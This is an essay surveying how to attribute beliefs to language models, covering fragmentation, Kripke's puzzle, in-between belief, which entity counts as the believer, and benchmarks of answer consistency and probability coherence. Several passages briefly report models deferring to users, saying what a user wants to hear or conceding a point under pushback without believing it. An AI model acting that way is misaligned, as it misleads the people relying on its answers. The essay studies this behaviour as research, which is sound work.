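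Lewis explained that his beliefs came in overlapping fragments, and that different fragments guided him in different situations. One fragment contained his belief about the street, another contained his belief about the railway, and both contained the belief that the two were parallel. Each fragment was consistent, and none contained all three beliefs, so he never believed their conjunction. He also didn't believe every proposition, as he would have if all his beliefs together had been closed under deduction. When the fragments came together, his beliefs changed, and he concluded that the street and the railway both ran roughly northeast–southwest.

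Robert Stalnaker used fragmentation to help explain why people don't believe everything that follows from their beliefs. Someone may hold p in one body of belief and "if p then q" in another, and not believe q until she combines them. Adam Elga and Agustín Rayo developed the idea further, arguing that a person has access to different information under different conditions (*Fragmentation and Representation Processing*). Most people struggle to think of an English word ending in "mt", but agree at once that "dreamt" is one. Whether they have this information depends on what they need it for. Egan (2021), in *Fragmented Models of Belief*, counts fragmentation's ability to handle all such cases, in which information guides only some of a person's behaviour, as an advantage.

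In the okapi case, one fragment might contain the beliefs that okapis belong to the giraffe family and that, if they do, they chew the cud. This fragment would guide the model's answers when a user asks about the animal's relatives. Another fragment, containing the denial that okapis chew the cud, would guide its answers when a user asks about digestion. These fragments resemble logicians' maximal consistent subsets, but each is also tied to the situations in which it operates. An interpreter can therefore test fragmentation by predicting how the model will answer a new question.

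If beliefs are fragmented, some apparent contradictions may not be real ones. Lai argues in *Fragmentation and the Preface Paradox* (2025) that none of the rational beliefs in that paradox are inconsistent. If Lai is right, a chatbot that gives a hundred answers and warns that some are probably wrong need not have inconsistent beliefs.

Fragments, like freely chosen closure functions, can fit any transcript, so an interpreter who adds a new one for every surprising answer has only redescribed the answers. Critics of fragmentation make the same complaint about people. To say that Lewis's beliefs about the street and the railway were in different fragments may only be another way of saying that he hadn't put them together. Egan favours fragmented models but lists how to construct them among the problems still to solve. *Fragmentation and Representation Processing* distinguishes fragmentation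 from a rival explanation of limited access, which concerns how thinkers process their representations. On such an account, a speaker could have a single body of information and fail to do the processing needed to extract an answer from it.

Inconsistent answers would be evidence of fragmentation if they followed a pattern. Questions about relatives should reliably get one answer and questions about digestion the other, including questions the interpreter did not use to draw the boundary. The model should also accept what follows from each answer, so that it says the okapi has a stomach with several chambers when the conversation is about giraffes. And when a user puts the two answers side by side, the model should settle on one view and keep to it. Unlike Lewis's repair, which was permanent, the model's lasts only for that conversation. Its weights stay the same, so the next user will encounter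 the same two fragments.

### Pierre, and models asked in two languages

Lewis could have found his mistake by thinking. Kripke's Pierre, who says "Londres est jolie" in French and "London is not pretty" in English, could not, because he doesn't know that he is talking about one city. Kripke went through the possible verdicts and found something wrong with each:

- **Pierre doesn't believe that London is pretty.** But he has taken back nothing that he said in French, and if he had never left France we would attribute this belief to him without hesitation.
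- **He doesn't believe that London is not pretty.** But he speaks English as his neighbours do, and we attribute this belief to those of them who say the same thing.
- **He believes neither.** This has both of the previous problems.
- **He believes both.** This is what the simple disquotational principle yields. Yet Pierre may be a leading logician who would never let a contradiction pass, and logic alone can't show him that anything is wrong.

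A common response is that Pierre thinks of the city in two different ways, so his beliefs do not contradict each other. Kripke offered no solution, but he showed that the puzzle does not depend on translation. In his other example, Peter learns that someone called Paderewski was a pianist, and later that a politician had the same name. Peter doubts that politicians have musical talent, so he assumes they were different men. He assents in English to both "Paderewski had musical talent" and "Paderewski had no musical talent", though the pianist and the politician were the same man.

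Suppose a model says in French that okapis chew the cud ("les okapis ruminent") and denies it in English. Like Pierre's, each of its answers may be sincere, and neither involves a logical error. But Pierre doesn't know that Londres is London, whereas a model good at translation will readily translate "ruminer" as "to chew the cud". Because the model has the information that connects its two answers and doesn't use it, it is more like Lewis with his inconsistent beliefs about the street and the railway.

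A model could be in Pierre's position if it has learned about one thing under two names without connecting them. For example, a village might have a German name and a Polish one, and be described as pretty in the German texts the model learned from and as ugly in the Polish ones. The interpreter can distinguish this case from fragmentation by first asking the model whether the two names refer to the same place. A model like Pierre will answer no or be unsure, and will revise one of its opinions when it learns that they do. A fragmented model will answer yes, and may still go on giving both descriptions until someone presents them together.

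### Between believing and not believing

So far the interpreter has assumed that, in any one situation, the model either believes that okapis chew the cud or doesn't. Schwitzgebel rejects this assumption and compares beliefs to personality traits. Being an extravert is just being disposed to act, feel and think in certain ways. Someone who is lively with friends and silent with strangers has only some of these dispositions, and it would be odd to insist that she must really either be an extravert or not be one. Similarly, a speaker with only some of the dispositions that make up a belief may be in between having it and lacking it.

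Schwitzgebel thinks that conscious experience is part of belief, so that something with no experiences could be an in-between believer at best, however consistent its answers. To set consciousness aside, he defines "belief*", which requires only the right behaviour and the cognitive dispositions we can describe in terms of behaviour. On his conditions, a language model believes* that okapis chew the cud if:

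- it consistently says so when someone asks directly;
- it often says so when the point matters to something else that it is writing;
- it rarely denies this, claims not to know, or denies what plainly follows from it;
- it commonly draws the plain conclusions, using its other beliefs*, when they matter to the text it is about to produce;
- all of this is fairly stable unless new evidence turns up.

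Schwitzgebel asked GPT-4 the manganese question before he asked Claude. He concluded that GPT-4 did not believe* that cobalt, iron or technetium was two places to the right of manganese. He thought it perhaps did believe* that Paris is the capital of France, because it kept to that answer when he suggested Nice and used the fact to recommend places to a traveller who wanted to avoid the capital. On manganese, he reached much the same conclusion about Claude, whose answers were sometimes right, sometimes wrong and sometimes plainly inconsistent. He therefore treats the chemical elements as a case where a model probably has no belief*, rather than an in-between belief. A better candidate for in-between belief would be a model that meets about half of the conditions, such as one that always says okapis chew the cud when asked but never relies on that when planning their care.

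In-between belief lets the interpreter describe such a model accurately without having to say either that it believes the claim or that it doesn't. But the label alone is little help in predicting what the model will do, because it covers both a model that affirms the claim but never uses it and one that constantly uses the claim but denies it when asked. The interpreter also needs to say which dispositions the model has. Whether she should speak of belief at all may then depend on what she wants to know. Schwitzgebel recommends a pragmatic approach, in which an attribution need only be good enough for its purpose. Someone using the model for a quiz could reasonably say that it believes okapis chew the cud, while a zoo that wants help feeding them should be more careful.

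Fragmentation and in-between belief can be hard to tell apart in a short transcript. If the model's conflicting responses divide by topic or situation, and the responses within each group are consistent, the interpreter should favor fragmentation. If the model affirms a claim but fails to use it within the same topic, and further questions reveal no such division, it is a case of in-between belief.

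### Too little coherence to interpret

Schwitzgebel also asked ChatGPT 4.5 whether waffles are better than eggs. Sometimes it chose waffles, sometimes it chose eggs, and sometimes it chose only when pressed and then reversed its answer. It seems pointless to ask which of these answers expressed its belief.

Wilder imagines an agent whose response to one situation is no help in predicting its response to another. Attributing beliefs to such an agent would be pointless, because we attribute beliefs to work out what an agent will do. At the other extreme, he describes an agent whose choices follow exactly from its probabilities and preferences. Predictability alone isn't enough for belief, because a system that answered "yes" to every question would be perfectly predictable, but not because it believed anything.

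Goldstein and Levinstein argue in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) that a language model could have internal states that represent the world even if its behaviour were too disorganised for it to have beliefs and desires. Such a model might store facts about okapis without having a belief about whether they chew the cud. They do not regard the evidence on whether language models have beliefs and desires as decisive.

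An interpreter who doesn't look carefully enough can easily miss a speaker's beliefs. If she mixes questions about relatives with questions about digestion, she will see disorder where a more careful interpreter would see two fragments. She should also distinguish having no belief from being unsure. A person who thinks a claim is 50% likely has a definite credence, even though they may guess "yes" one day and "no" the next. Given the chance, they will say that they don't know, and they will take the same bets on both days.

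The interpreter has a good case for "no belief" if the model's answers change with irrelevant details, such as a comma, and no grouping of the questions predicts them. The case is stronger if an answer doesn't even constrain the next few sentences, for example if the model says that okapis chew the cud and then describes a stomach that would make this impossible. If the model reasons consistently from its answer, the interpreter can at least attribute a short-lived belief to that instance.

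### How much consistency is enough

No speaker is consistent about everything, so an interpreter needs to know how much inconsistency she can tolerate. David Chalmers gives an optimistic answer for language models in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, using the term "quasi-belief". A system has a quasi-belief that p if we can interpret its behaviour, by an appropriate scheme, as that of something that believes p. Interpretationists define belief itself this way, but Chalmers offers this only as the definition of a new term. Someone who thinks real belief requires more than behaviour can still agree that a model quasi-believes that Paris is in France.

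Chalmers admits that quasi-beliefs are easy to have. *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (Congdon, 2025) quotes his example of a Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, which we can interpret as believing that the flat has a certain shape. But not all behaviour supports quasi-beliefs, and a critic could argue that language models lack even these because their behaviour is too unstable to interpret. Chalmers replies that "a core of consistency is enough for interpretation to get a grip". He thinks that current models are consistent enough to have many quasi-beliefs, though in some areas they will be too inconsistent to have any.

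Congdon objects that a single instruction to act as a villain instantly inverts a model's quasi-beliefs. If a prompt can do that, he argues, these are predictions about what fits the context, not psychological states. This is a good objection to reading beliefs off whatever character the model is playing, but the inversion may be superficial. Beckmann and Butlin cite work in which an assistant playing Voldemort still refused harmful requests. They also cite experiments in which models convincingly played historical figures while their internal representations of what is true stayed largely the same. If the villain's opinions disappear as soon as something else depends on them, the interpreter can treat them as part of the performance.

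A different objection is that the core may not extend to less familiar topics. A model gives stable answers about Paris and draws sensible conclusions from them, but its training texts mention the capital of France constantly and the okapi's stomach rarely. Its success with Paris is therefore weak evidence that it has any settled view about okapis, even if it answers in the same confident tone. We usually assume that a neighbour who reasons sensibly about Paris will also reason sensibly about a new topic, and long experience of other people supports this assumption. We have much less experience of language models, and they can be reliable on one question and erratic on another that looks no harder.

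This counts against an interpreter who treats the stable core as a reason to apply the principle of charity everywhere, and so dismisses the model's odd answers about okapis as noise. It doesn't refute Chalmers, who allows for areas without quasi-beliefs. For Schwitzgebel, the practical problem is finding where a model's beliefs* end and its "wobbly responding" begins, and he doubts that any sharp criterion will work. The interpreter has to test each area separately. If she finds that the model is stable and draws the right conclusions about other little-known hoofed animals, she has some reason to expect the same for okapis.

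### More than one believer

If two people disagree about okapis, neither has contradicted herself. Likewise, conflicting answers in two conversations with a language model may not be a self-contradiction, depending on who or what holds the beliefs.

Chalmers rejects the obvious candidate for the believer, the model itself (the function that the weights define), partly because its behaviour varies so much between contexts. Beckmann and Butlin summarise his two other reasons, which are that a model in this sense is abstract and need not be running anywhere, and that it doesn't change during a conversation. Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman, who approach the question as interpretationists, agree about the varying behaviour. They look for something whose behaviour we can predict by attributing to it a coherent and fairly simple set of beliefs and desires, and they warn against dividing the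 system more finely than this requires. They think the believer is the instance, which tends to be helpful, honest and harmless and also pursues whatever goals its prompt gives it.

An instance is not a piece of hardware, because a data centre in New York may process a user's first message and one in Texas the second, while each chip works on many conversations at once. Chalmers argues that there can still be a lasting speaker, against those who conclude that it is only an illusion. His example, which *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?* retells, is an Amazon shopping cart. The cart is a real object that a shopper can rely on, even though machines all over the world keep track of what is in it.

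Chalmers prefers the *thread*, the series of instances that successively handle one conversation. Suppose a service switches models halfway through a conversation, and the first model says that okapis chew the cud but the second denies it. On Chalmers's view, one thread has changed its mind or contradicted itself. Beckmann and Butlin see two minds. As a model processes text, it stores intermediate results that its later steps draw on, and these can include something like beliefs and plans. When Claude wrote a rhyming couplet, for example, a representation of the last word, "rabbit", was active before Claude started the second line. A new model can't use its predecessor's stored results, so it has to reread the conversation and build its own, and it might well choose a different rhyme.

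Beckmann and Butlin add two candidates based on personas, which are stable characters that a model can adopt repeatedly, such as the helpful assistant or "Aura", Chalmers's name for the conscious being that some users believe they have awakened in a chatbot. Lu and colleagues recorded a model's internal activity during a conversation that encouraged it to dwell on its own experience. The activity moved steadily away from the assistant's usual region, and when the researchers pushed it back, the talk of being conscious stopped. In a small experiment, Beckmann and Butlin altered only the results that the model had stored while writing as Aura. When asked ten times who it was, the unaltered model called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time, while the altered model always called itself a language model.

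If personas are the believers, there are two ways to count them. On the *instance-persona* view, a believer is one stretch of one conversation in which a single persona is active. On the *model-persona* view, a believer is whatever in the model produces that persona, so the assistant in one conversation and the assistant in another are the same believer. The table shows what each view implies about the answers "yes" and "no" to the okapi question.

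| Believer | In separate conversations, same persona | In one conversation, same persona | In one conversation, before and after a change of persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Conflict | Conflict | Conflict |
| Instance | Two believers | Conflict or change of mind | Conflict or change of mind |
| Instance-persona | Two believers | Conflict or change of mind | Two believers |
| Model-persona | One believer with conflicting beliefs | Conflict or change of mind | Two believers |

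Beckmann and Butlin discuss the conflict in the last row by imagining two users who credibly tell two instances of Aura inconsistent things about a recent event, so that one mind comes to believe both p and not-p. They don't find this very troubling, because such a mind has branches, and different experiences explain the different beliefs, as they do when a person believes one thing at twenty and another at forty. This defence doesn't cover the original okapi case, because neither user there told the model anything about okapis, so the two branches had no different evidence to explain their different answers. On the model-persona view, the assistant's beliefs about okapis are inconsistent in the ordinary way, unless one answer was a slip.

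An interpreter can always remove a contradiction by attributing the conflicting assertions to different believers, but she should add a believer only if this lets her predict more than the answer she is trying to explain. A change of persona should alter many things together, such as the model's values, its manner and its account of what it is, and all of them should change back together. If only the answer about okapis changes, she has no reason to suppose that someone else is speaking. Congdon goes furthest in dividing up believers, suggesting that threads exist, if at all, only at the level of the single token, as a product of the weights and the text so far. Such a believer would not last long enough to contradict itself or for its beliefs to predict anything.

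She can also put the two answers side by side and see what happens. A single fragmented believer should recognise both as its own and try to reconcile them, as Lewis did. Two separate instances can't do this, because neither has access to the other's conversation. The test is less clear for two personas in the same conversation, since the later one can draw on everything the earlier one said and may defend, correct or disown the earlier answer. Beckmann and Butlin count this shared memory as a drawback of the instance-persona view, because it implies that a new mind can start out already connected to another mind's thoughts.

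## Tests of logical consistency in models' answers

A conflict between two answers about okapis might be a fluke. To find out how common such conflicts are, researchers put many linked questions to a model and count how often its answers fail to fit together. A high count doesn't show that the model has inconsistent beliefs, because two answers can conflict for at least five reasons:

- **Ignorance.** The model knows nothing about the okapi's stomach and guesses each time.
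- **Misreading.** It takes one of the questions to ask something else.
- **Sampling noise.** It could have given either answer to either question, and chance decided.
- **Deference.** It says what the user seems to want to hear.
- **Conflicting beliefs.** It believes one thing when it answers the first question and the opposite when it answers the second.

### Rewording and negating a question

The simplest test is to ask a model the same question twice in different words. *Enriching a Model's Notion of Belief using a Persistent Memory* (2021) gives the example of "Are eagles birds?" and "Is an eagle a type of bird?" A system that believes eagles are birds should answer both the same way. In the same year, Yanai Elazar and co-authors had models fill the gap in differently worded versions of the same factual sentence, and found that their answers often differed.

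An early forum post, *GPT-3, belief, and consistency*, suggests one reason a model's answers may be inconsistent. People write school science in one style and flat-earth rants in another, so a model that matches the style of its prompt may seem to believe the earth is round in one case and flat in the other.

To tell whether rewording a question changes a model's answers, an interpreter needs to know how often they differ when the wording stays the same. Suppose a model answers yes to "Do okapis chew the cud?" in 80% of new conversations. Two answers to this question will then differ 32% of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2). If the model answers yes to a paraphrase 78% of the time, answers to the two wordings will differ 33% of the time, and nearly all of that is random variation. If it answers yes to the paraphrase only 30% of the time, they will differ 62% of the time, so the wording affects the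 answers.

Setting the temperature to 0 hides this sampling noise without removing its cause. A model that gives "Yes" a probability of 0.51 will then always answer yes, and if a paraphrase of the question lowers that probability to 0.49, it will always answer no. The two answers look like a firm contradiction, but the model gave yes and no nearly equal probability both times.

Rewording a question can also change how the model interprets it. *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It* (2026) uses the template "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?", with 18 different verbs in place of "believe". If a user says she believes that okapis lay eggs and asks whether she believes it, the answer is yes. A model that says no has probably judged whether okapis lay eggs instead. Some versions of the prompt therefore tell the model that its job is not to check facts,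 while others tell it to check them. Success depends on the phrasing, as the title says. An interpreter who didn't notice the misreading might record a contradiction when the model had answered two different questions.

A negation test pairs a question with its opposite, such as "Do okapis chew the cud?" and "Is it false that okapis chew the cud?" Answering yes to both is inconsistent, but the model may tend to say yes or respond as if the word "false" were absent. A model that guessed at random would also give the same answer to both questions half the time. The interpreter can check for the first two problems by asking whether it is false that Paris is in France. If the model says yes to that too, its difficulty is with negated questions rather than with the subject of okapis.

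### Answers that imply other answers

Someone who believes that eagles are birds should also accept much of what that implies. *Enriching a Model's Notion of Belief using a Persistent Memory* gives the examples "Eagles lay eggs" and "Eagles have feathers". The paper treats belief as a matter of degree because implications can have exceptions and a system may reason imperfectly.

*BeliefBank* used a solver to flip answers that clashed with such links, and it could also show the model some of its earlier answers along with a new question. Like choosing a maximal consistent subset, flipping answers makes the set of statements more consistent without showing why they clashed. The solver cannot show this because it treats a guess and a settled belief alike if the model gave them with equal confidence.

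In 2024, Lukas Berglund and co-authors described the "reversal curse", in which models trained on statements of the form "A is B" fail to learn "B is A". For example, a model might name a town's mayor when asked who the mayor is, but fail to identify that person when given only the name. A model that says it doesn't know has not contradicted itself. Its failure resembles the difficulty people have in finding a word that ends in "mt", since the model can use the information to answer one question but not the other.

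Also in 2024, Ward, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits*, tested whether models' beliefs are logically coherent, judging only by their answers. Each item has three parts:

1. Birds have wings.
2. A blackbird is a bird.
3. Blackbirds have wings.

A model scores 1 if it accepts all three and 0 if it accepts the first two but rejects the third. If it rejects either of the first two, the item doesn't count. Ward and colleagues tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral at temperature 0 and found no clear trend. Claude Instant 1.2 was the most coherent and accurate model.

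That combination points to a weakness in the test. All three statements about blackbirds are true, so a model that had learned each one separately would count as coherent without drawing any inference, as would a model that said yes to everything. The scoring can also penalise reasonable answers. Someone who agrees that birds can fly and that a penguin is a bird, but denies that penguins can fly, has understood "birds can fly" as a generalisation with exceptions.

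Researchers can test whether a model can draw an inference by giving it arguments whose conclusions it would otherwise reject. *BIS Reasoning 1.0* (Nguyen, Tachibana and colleagues, 2026) collects such "belief-inconsistent" syllogisms in Japanese. An okapi version would be: all animals with striped legs lay eggs, okapis have striped legs, so okapis lay eggs. A model that recognises this argument as valid can't be relying on what it knows about okapis. If the same model asserts p and "if p then q" but denies q, an inability to reason is a poor explanation.

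*The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) describes tests with a generator–evaluator structure, in which a model first generates something and then evaluates it. In one test, the model changes a multiple-choice question so that "None of the above" is the correct answer, then answers the new question. If it answers wrongly, ignorance is a less likely explanation because the model wrote the question, although it may have made a mistake in writing it.

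Other researchers give a model a new fact and check whether it draws the consequences. Niwa, Kaneko and Inui introduce a benchmark for this, TempRIPPLE, in *文脈内知識は LLMの信念体系に整合的に統合されるか？* (roughly, "Is in-context knowledge coherently integrated into an LLM's belief system?"). Suppose a user mentions that the okapis' keeper has retired. The model should say so if asked, and it should also stop assuming that she will feed the animals tomorrow. The benchmark results suggest that current models don't integrate new facts coherently with their existing beliefs. One possible reason is that the models never believed the user and only repeated the new fact when asked about it.

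### Neighbouring facts

Most facts about a subject don't strictly follow from one another, but someone who knows one usually knows some of the others. In *Illusions of Confidence?*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested whether correct answers to neighbouring questions predict how firmly a model will keep to its answer. One of their questions was who the Brazilian vice-president of the International Mathematical Union was in 2012 (Marcelo Viana), and a neighbouring question might concern the rest of his career.

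They used 2,000 facts that don't change over time, with about eight neighbours each. They put each main question to the model 30 times and each neighbouring question 10 times. The score multiplies the share of correct answers to the main question, p, by the geometric mean of the shares for its m neighbours:

Score = p × (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₘ)^(1/m)

Suppose a model always answers the main question correctly, and answers four neighbours correctly 100%, 100%, 90% and 10% of the time. The neighbours' ordinary average is 0.75, but the score is only 0.55, because one low value sharply lowers a geometric mean.

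Xu and colleagues then tried to mislead a model about the facts it had answered correctly every time. In the peer test, other AI agents gave a plausible wrong answer, such as "Jacob Palis" in place of Viana, or talked about the wrong person without answering the question. In the source test, the misleading material came from sources ranging from social media to academic papers. The table shows how much accuracy fell, as a percentage of its original level, for the 35% of facts with the highest scores and the 35% with the lowest.

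| Model | Peers, high score | Peers, low score | Sources, high score | Sources, low score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B | 16.0 | 25.7 | 12.8 | 20.5 |
| Qwen3 30B Instruct | 17.6 | 28.8 | 14.6 | 24.3 |
| Qwen3 30B Thinking | 11.3 | 22.6 | 12.3 | 22.1 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 18.7 | 28.3 | 11.8 | 19.3 |

The high-scoring facts held up better in every comparison. In the Qwen2.5 family, the gap between high- and low-scoring facts showed no clear trend from the 1.5-billion-parameter model to the 72-billion one. A pilot study shows that repeating an answer is weak evidence that a model holds it firmly. Qwen3 Instruct answered each of 995 questions correctly 30 times out of 30, but its accuracy on them fell to 33.8% under interference.

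Thirty correct answers rule out ignorance of the main fact and much, but not all, sampling noise. A model that was wrong 5% of the time would still have a 21% chance of answering correctly 30 times in a row. Deference also remains possible, since a model could still believe that it was Viana and say "Palis" to fit in.

The model may also have changed its mind for a good reason. Agreement among several agents is some evidence that they are right, and a speaker who knows little else about Viana has less evidence to weigh against it. One truthful agent among the misleading ones improved accuracy markedly, as a single dissenter did in Solomon Asch's experiments on human conformity. Both explanations fit this result, because a dissenter reduces the pressure to conform and also weakens the evidence that the majority is right.

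Asking the model to reconsider its answer is more informative. For the low-scoring facts in the peer test, reconsidering reduced Qwen3 Instruct's loss of accuracy from 28.8% to 16.0%. If a model changes its answer from "Palis" back to "Viana" when asked to reconsider, "Palis" was not its considered answer. Asking for reasoning before the answer was less reliable and increased Qwen2.5's loss on such facts from 25.7% to 31.6%.

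The score measures correctness rather than coherence. A model that answered every question about the okapi's diet and relatives as if the animal were a kind of horse would be coherent but score close to zero. Xu and colleagues describe the score as a proxy for robust belief and say they have not validated it against human judgements of understanding.

They also trained Qwen2.5 on 100 facts it hadn't known, rewarding it for giving the same answer whatever text came before the question. Trained this way, the model got 60.6% right on average under interference, compared with 33.4% for the better of two standard training methods. This shows that training can make answers steadier, but not that links between facts keep them steady, because the training rewarded steadiness directly.

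### Pushback from the user

Tests across a conversation often challenge a model's initial answer, for instance with "Are you sure? I thought okapis didn't chew the cud." The scoring method in *Firm or Fickle?* (2025) accounts for how early a model changes its answer and whether it recovers. Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Belief?*, compared the effects of persuasive strategies on six models over several turns, with questions on factual knowledge, medicine and social bias. The word "stated" in the title matters because a model that changes its answer may have changed its belief or may only be deferring to the user.

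*Do Large Language Models Defend Their Beliefs Consistently?* proposes that any model, stubborn or compliant, should on average give way no more often when it is confident than when it is less confident. This standard can help separate the two explanations. A model that gives way mostly on answers it was unsure of may be revising weak beliefs, while deference is more likely if its confidence makes no difference.

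The interpreter can also ask a further question whose answer depends on the new claim. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, a language model judges whether the reply to such a question fits the claim, contradicts it, hedges or makes no sense. Suppose a user has just got a model to agree that okapis don't chew the cud. If the model then describes how okapis bring up their food and chew it again, it conceded the point without believing it.

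Models are sometimes right to change an answer. *When Should Models Change Their Minds?* (2026) distinguishes three failures: dropping a belief that the evidence still supports, failing to update one when the evidence changes, and being swayed by irrelevant material. Its benchmark, BeliefTrack, uses closed puzzles about discovering a rule or diagnosing a circuit, so a program can work out exactly what the evidence supports at each turn. Justified changes therefore aren't counted as inconsistencies. Several models failed badly, though a model may fail because it can't solve the puzzle.

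### Questions with no wrong answer

Consistency tests that use questions with known answers favour models that know more. Suppose one model answers yes-or-no questions correctly 90% of the time and another 60% of the time, and each answers independently every time it is asked. Two answers to the same question will match 82% of the time for the first model (0.9² + 0.1²) and 52% for the second (0.6² + 0.4²). The first model's higher consistency score comes entirely from its accuracy.

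Tsujimura, Rikters and colleagues removed this advantage in *Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models*, which appeared at the ACL computational linguistics conference in July 2026. They wrote multiple-choice questions in which every option is correct, then checked whether the model's belief stayed consistent after they extended the context. As a simplified example, suppose you tell a model that four stalls are free and ask which one the new okapi should have. After more conversation that leaves all four free, you ask again. Because any stall is a correct answer, knowing more about okapis won't help the model repeat its choice.

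The researchers were interested in whether people can read a model's context as a record of its reasoning, which requires its beliefs to develop in step with the text. Their method also isolates reasoning failures and biases. (A model that always picked the first option would otherwise look perfectly consistent.)

Further training on code and mathematical text made models more consistent, but these models also made more logical errors. Size alone did not improve consistency. Tsujimura and colleagues conclude that consistency of belief and surface consistency don't necessarily go together. A good score on entailment questions therefore can't replace a test of whether a model's beliefs last.

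When a model chooses between equally good options, ignorance can't explain a change of answer, because there is no fact to know. But such a choice is closer to making a decision than to forming a belief. A model might give inconsistent answers about which stall it chose and still answer consistently when asked whether okapis chew the cud.

### Keeping a secret target

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, also used a task in which the model may choose any answer, a version of twenty questions. They gave one model ten candidates, either numbers from 0 to 99 or entities from various categories, and told it to pick one secretly. Another model tried to identify the pick with yes-or-no questions. After each turn, the researchers copied the dialogue into a separate branch and asked there which candidate the first model had selected, so the question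 did not appear in the main game's context.

They distinguish external inconsistency, in which a model's answers contradict each other, from implicit inconsistency, in which the answers are compatible but the target changes. In one of their examples, the model starts with an Arctic bear as its target and later switches to a panda. All its answers so far are true of both animals, so the other player can't notice the switch.

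The table shows the percentage of turns at which the target changed and the percentage of dialogues in which a language model judge found a contradiction.

| Model | Numbers: target changed | Numbers: contradiction | Entities: target changed | Entities: contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 43.4 | 0 | 22.6 | 0 |
| Seed-1.6 | 17.4 | 42.9 | 11.3 | 0 |
| Seed-1.6, reasoning | 28.6 | 0 | 11.1 | 4.9 |
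| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 38.5 | 81.0 | 37.7 | 41.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning | 54.3 | 28.6 | 27.0 | 7.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100 | 0 | 12.3 | 2.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reasoning | 71.2 | 0 | 33.4 | 2.4 |

GPT-4o never contradicted itself but often changed its target, so a transcript without contradictions doesn't show that the model kept the same target throughout. Most of the models changed target at least once in every dialogue, though even a 12% chance of a change at each turn would produce at least one change in about 92% of 20-turn games. These are older models, and newer ones may do better.

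Sampling noise in the target-keeping model's answers probably doesn't explain most of the results without reasoning, since the researchers set that model's temperature to 0. They could not do this for some of the reasoning versions, including Claude's. Misreading may explain Claude's result with numbers. The question in the side branch asked for the target's index, a digit from 0 to 9, which a model could easily confuse with the target number itself. Asking for the number directly would test this.

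The models kept their targets much better when the target appeared in the context. This suggests that many of them never had a fixed target. Each time someone asks, a model that hasn't written down a target can produce a candidate that fits the conversation so far. This would match Shanahan and colleagues' description of a model that keeps many characters open at once. If so, the changes show that the model had no lasting belief about the target, not that it had two conflicting beliefs. Luo and colleagues refer to the model's "internal belief state", but their evidence for it is still the model's answer to a question.

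Their attempt to fix the problem shows that training can reduce one kind of inconsistency much more than the other. They trained Qwen2.5 14B in the number game to keep its answers in the side branch close to its first one. The share of turns with a changed target fell from 36.8% to 14.0%, but the judge still found a contradiction in every dialogue. The model had learned to name the same target when asked, but not to play as if that were its target. With a different training objective, contradictions fell to 14.3% of dialogues, but the target still changed at 31.6% of turns.

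### Separating the explanations

Repeating the same prompt is the basic control for sampling noise. *From Drift to Coherence* reports that models' probabilities fluctuate before settling when researchers repeatedly ask for answers in sequence, so the interpreter should start a new conversation for each repetition. She also needs enough repetitions. If a model answers yes about 80% of the time and she asks each wording 50 times, a difference of less than about 16 percentage points between two wordings could easily be chance.

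Asking a model the same question repeatedly can't reveal a mistake it makes every time. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, compared the same models with reasoning on and off, using 74,944 samples from five benchmarks. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers were more likely to match when reasoning was on. On open-ended questions, reasoning reduced the number of distinct answers to 43–65% of the number without it. A reasoning model that gives the same answer 30 times may therefore hold a settled belief or may have misread the question the same way each time.

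The other explanations need controls of their own:

| Explanation | Control | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Allow "I don't know" and ask about neighbouring facts | The model takes the option or gets the neighbours wrong |
| Misreading | Have the model restate the question, and ask one of the same form about a familiar fact | The restatement is wrong, or the same error appears |
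| Deference | Have the user suggest yes, no or nothing | The answer follows the suggestion, but further questions show no change of view |
| Conflicting beliefs | Ask new questions that depend on each answer | Each answer comes with its own consequences |

An interpreter who has ruled out one of the other explanations shouldn't yet attribute conflicting beliefs, because several explanations can apply at once. A model that knows little about okapis will probably also vary more between samples and give way more easily to a user. She can separate these effects by changing one thing at a time. For example, she could word a question about cud-chewing in two ways, ask each version with and without a user's suggestion, and run each of the four prompts 50 times. If the two wordings still get opposite answers without a suggestion, and the model reasons consistently from each answer, she has good evidence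 that its beliefs conflict.

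## Tests of coherence in models' stated probabilities

If a model's answers to two users conflict on whether okapis chew the cud, the model may be uncertain. Asking for a probability allows the answer to reflect that uncertainty and gives the interpreter numbers to check against the probability axioms. But there are several ways to get probabilities from a model, and the results don't always agree.

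### Three numbers that look like a credence

Suppose the interpreter asks whether okapis chew the cud. She could record any of these:

- **The stated probability.** The model writes "80%".
- **The token probability.** The model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.95 as the first token of its answer.
- **The answer frequency.** The model says yes in 47 of 50 new conversations.

If the model answers immediately at temperature 1, the frequency of an answer will approach its token probability over many repetitions of the question. The two differ at other temperatures, and also when the model reasons first. Its reasoning may make the answer almost certain in each conversation, with "Yes" having a probability of 0.99 in some and 0.01 in others. The token probability in one conversation is then a poor guide to how often the model says yes across conversations.

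The stated probability is the content of an assertion, and it can differ greatly from the token probability. Li, He and Li (2026) compared the two in *Beyond Calibration*, using Qwen3.8-27B with reasoning off. Each of their 160 items had three possible labels, exactly one of which applied. For each label, they asked the model whether it applied and, separately, whether it did not. The two probabilities should add up to 1. On average, the sums missed 1 by 0.293 for token probabilities and by 0.122 for stated probabilities. The token sums tended to be too low and the stated sums slightly too high. Going by token probabilities, the model said no to both a statement and its negation in 196 of 480 pairs.

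Li and colleagues say that a language model has no single probability for an answer. The model could still have a single credence, just as a room has a temperature even when two thermometers in it disagree. But at most one of two different probabilities can match that credence, and the interpreter needs a reason for choosing one.

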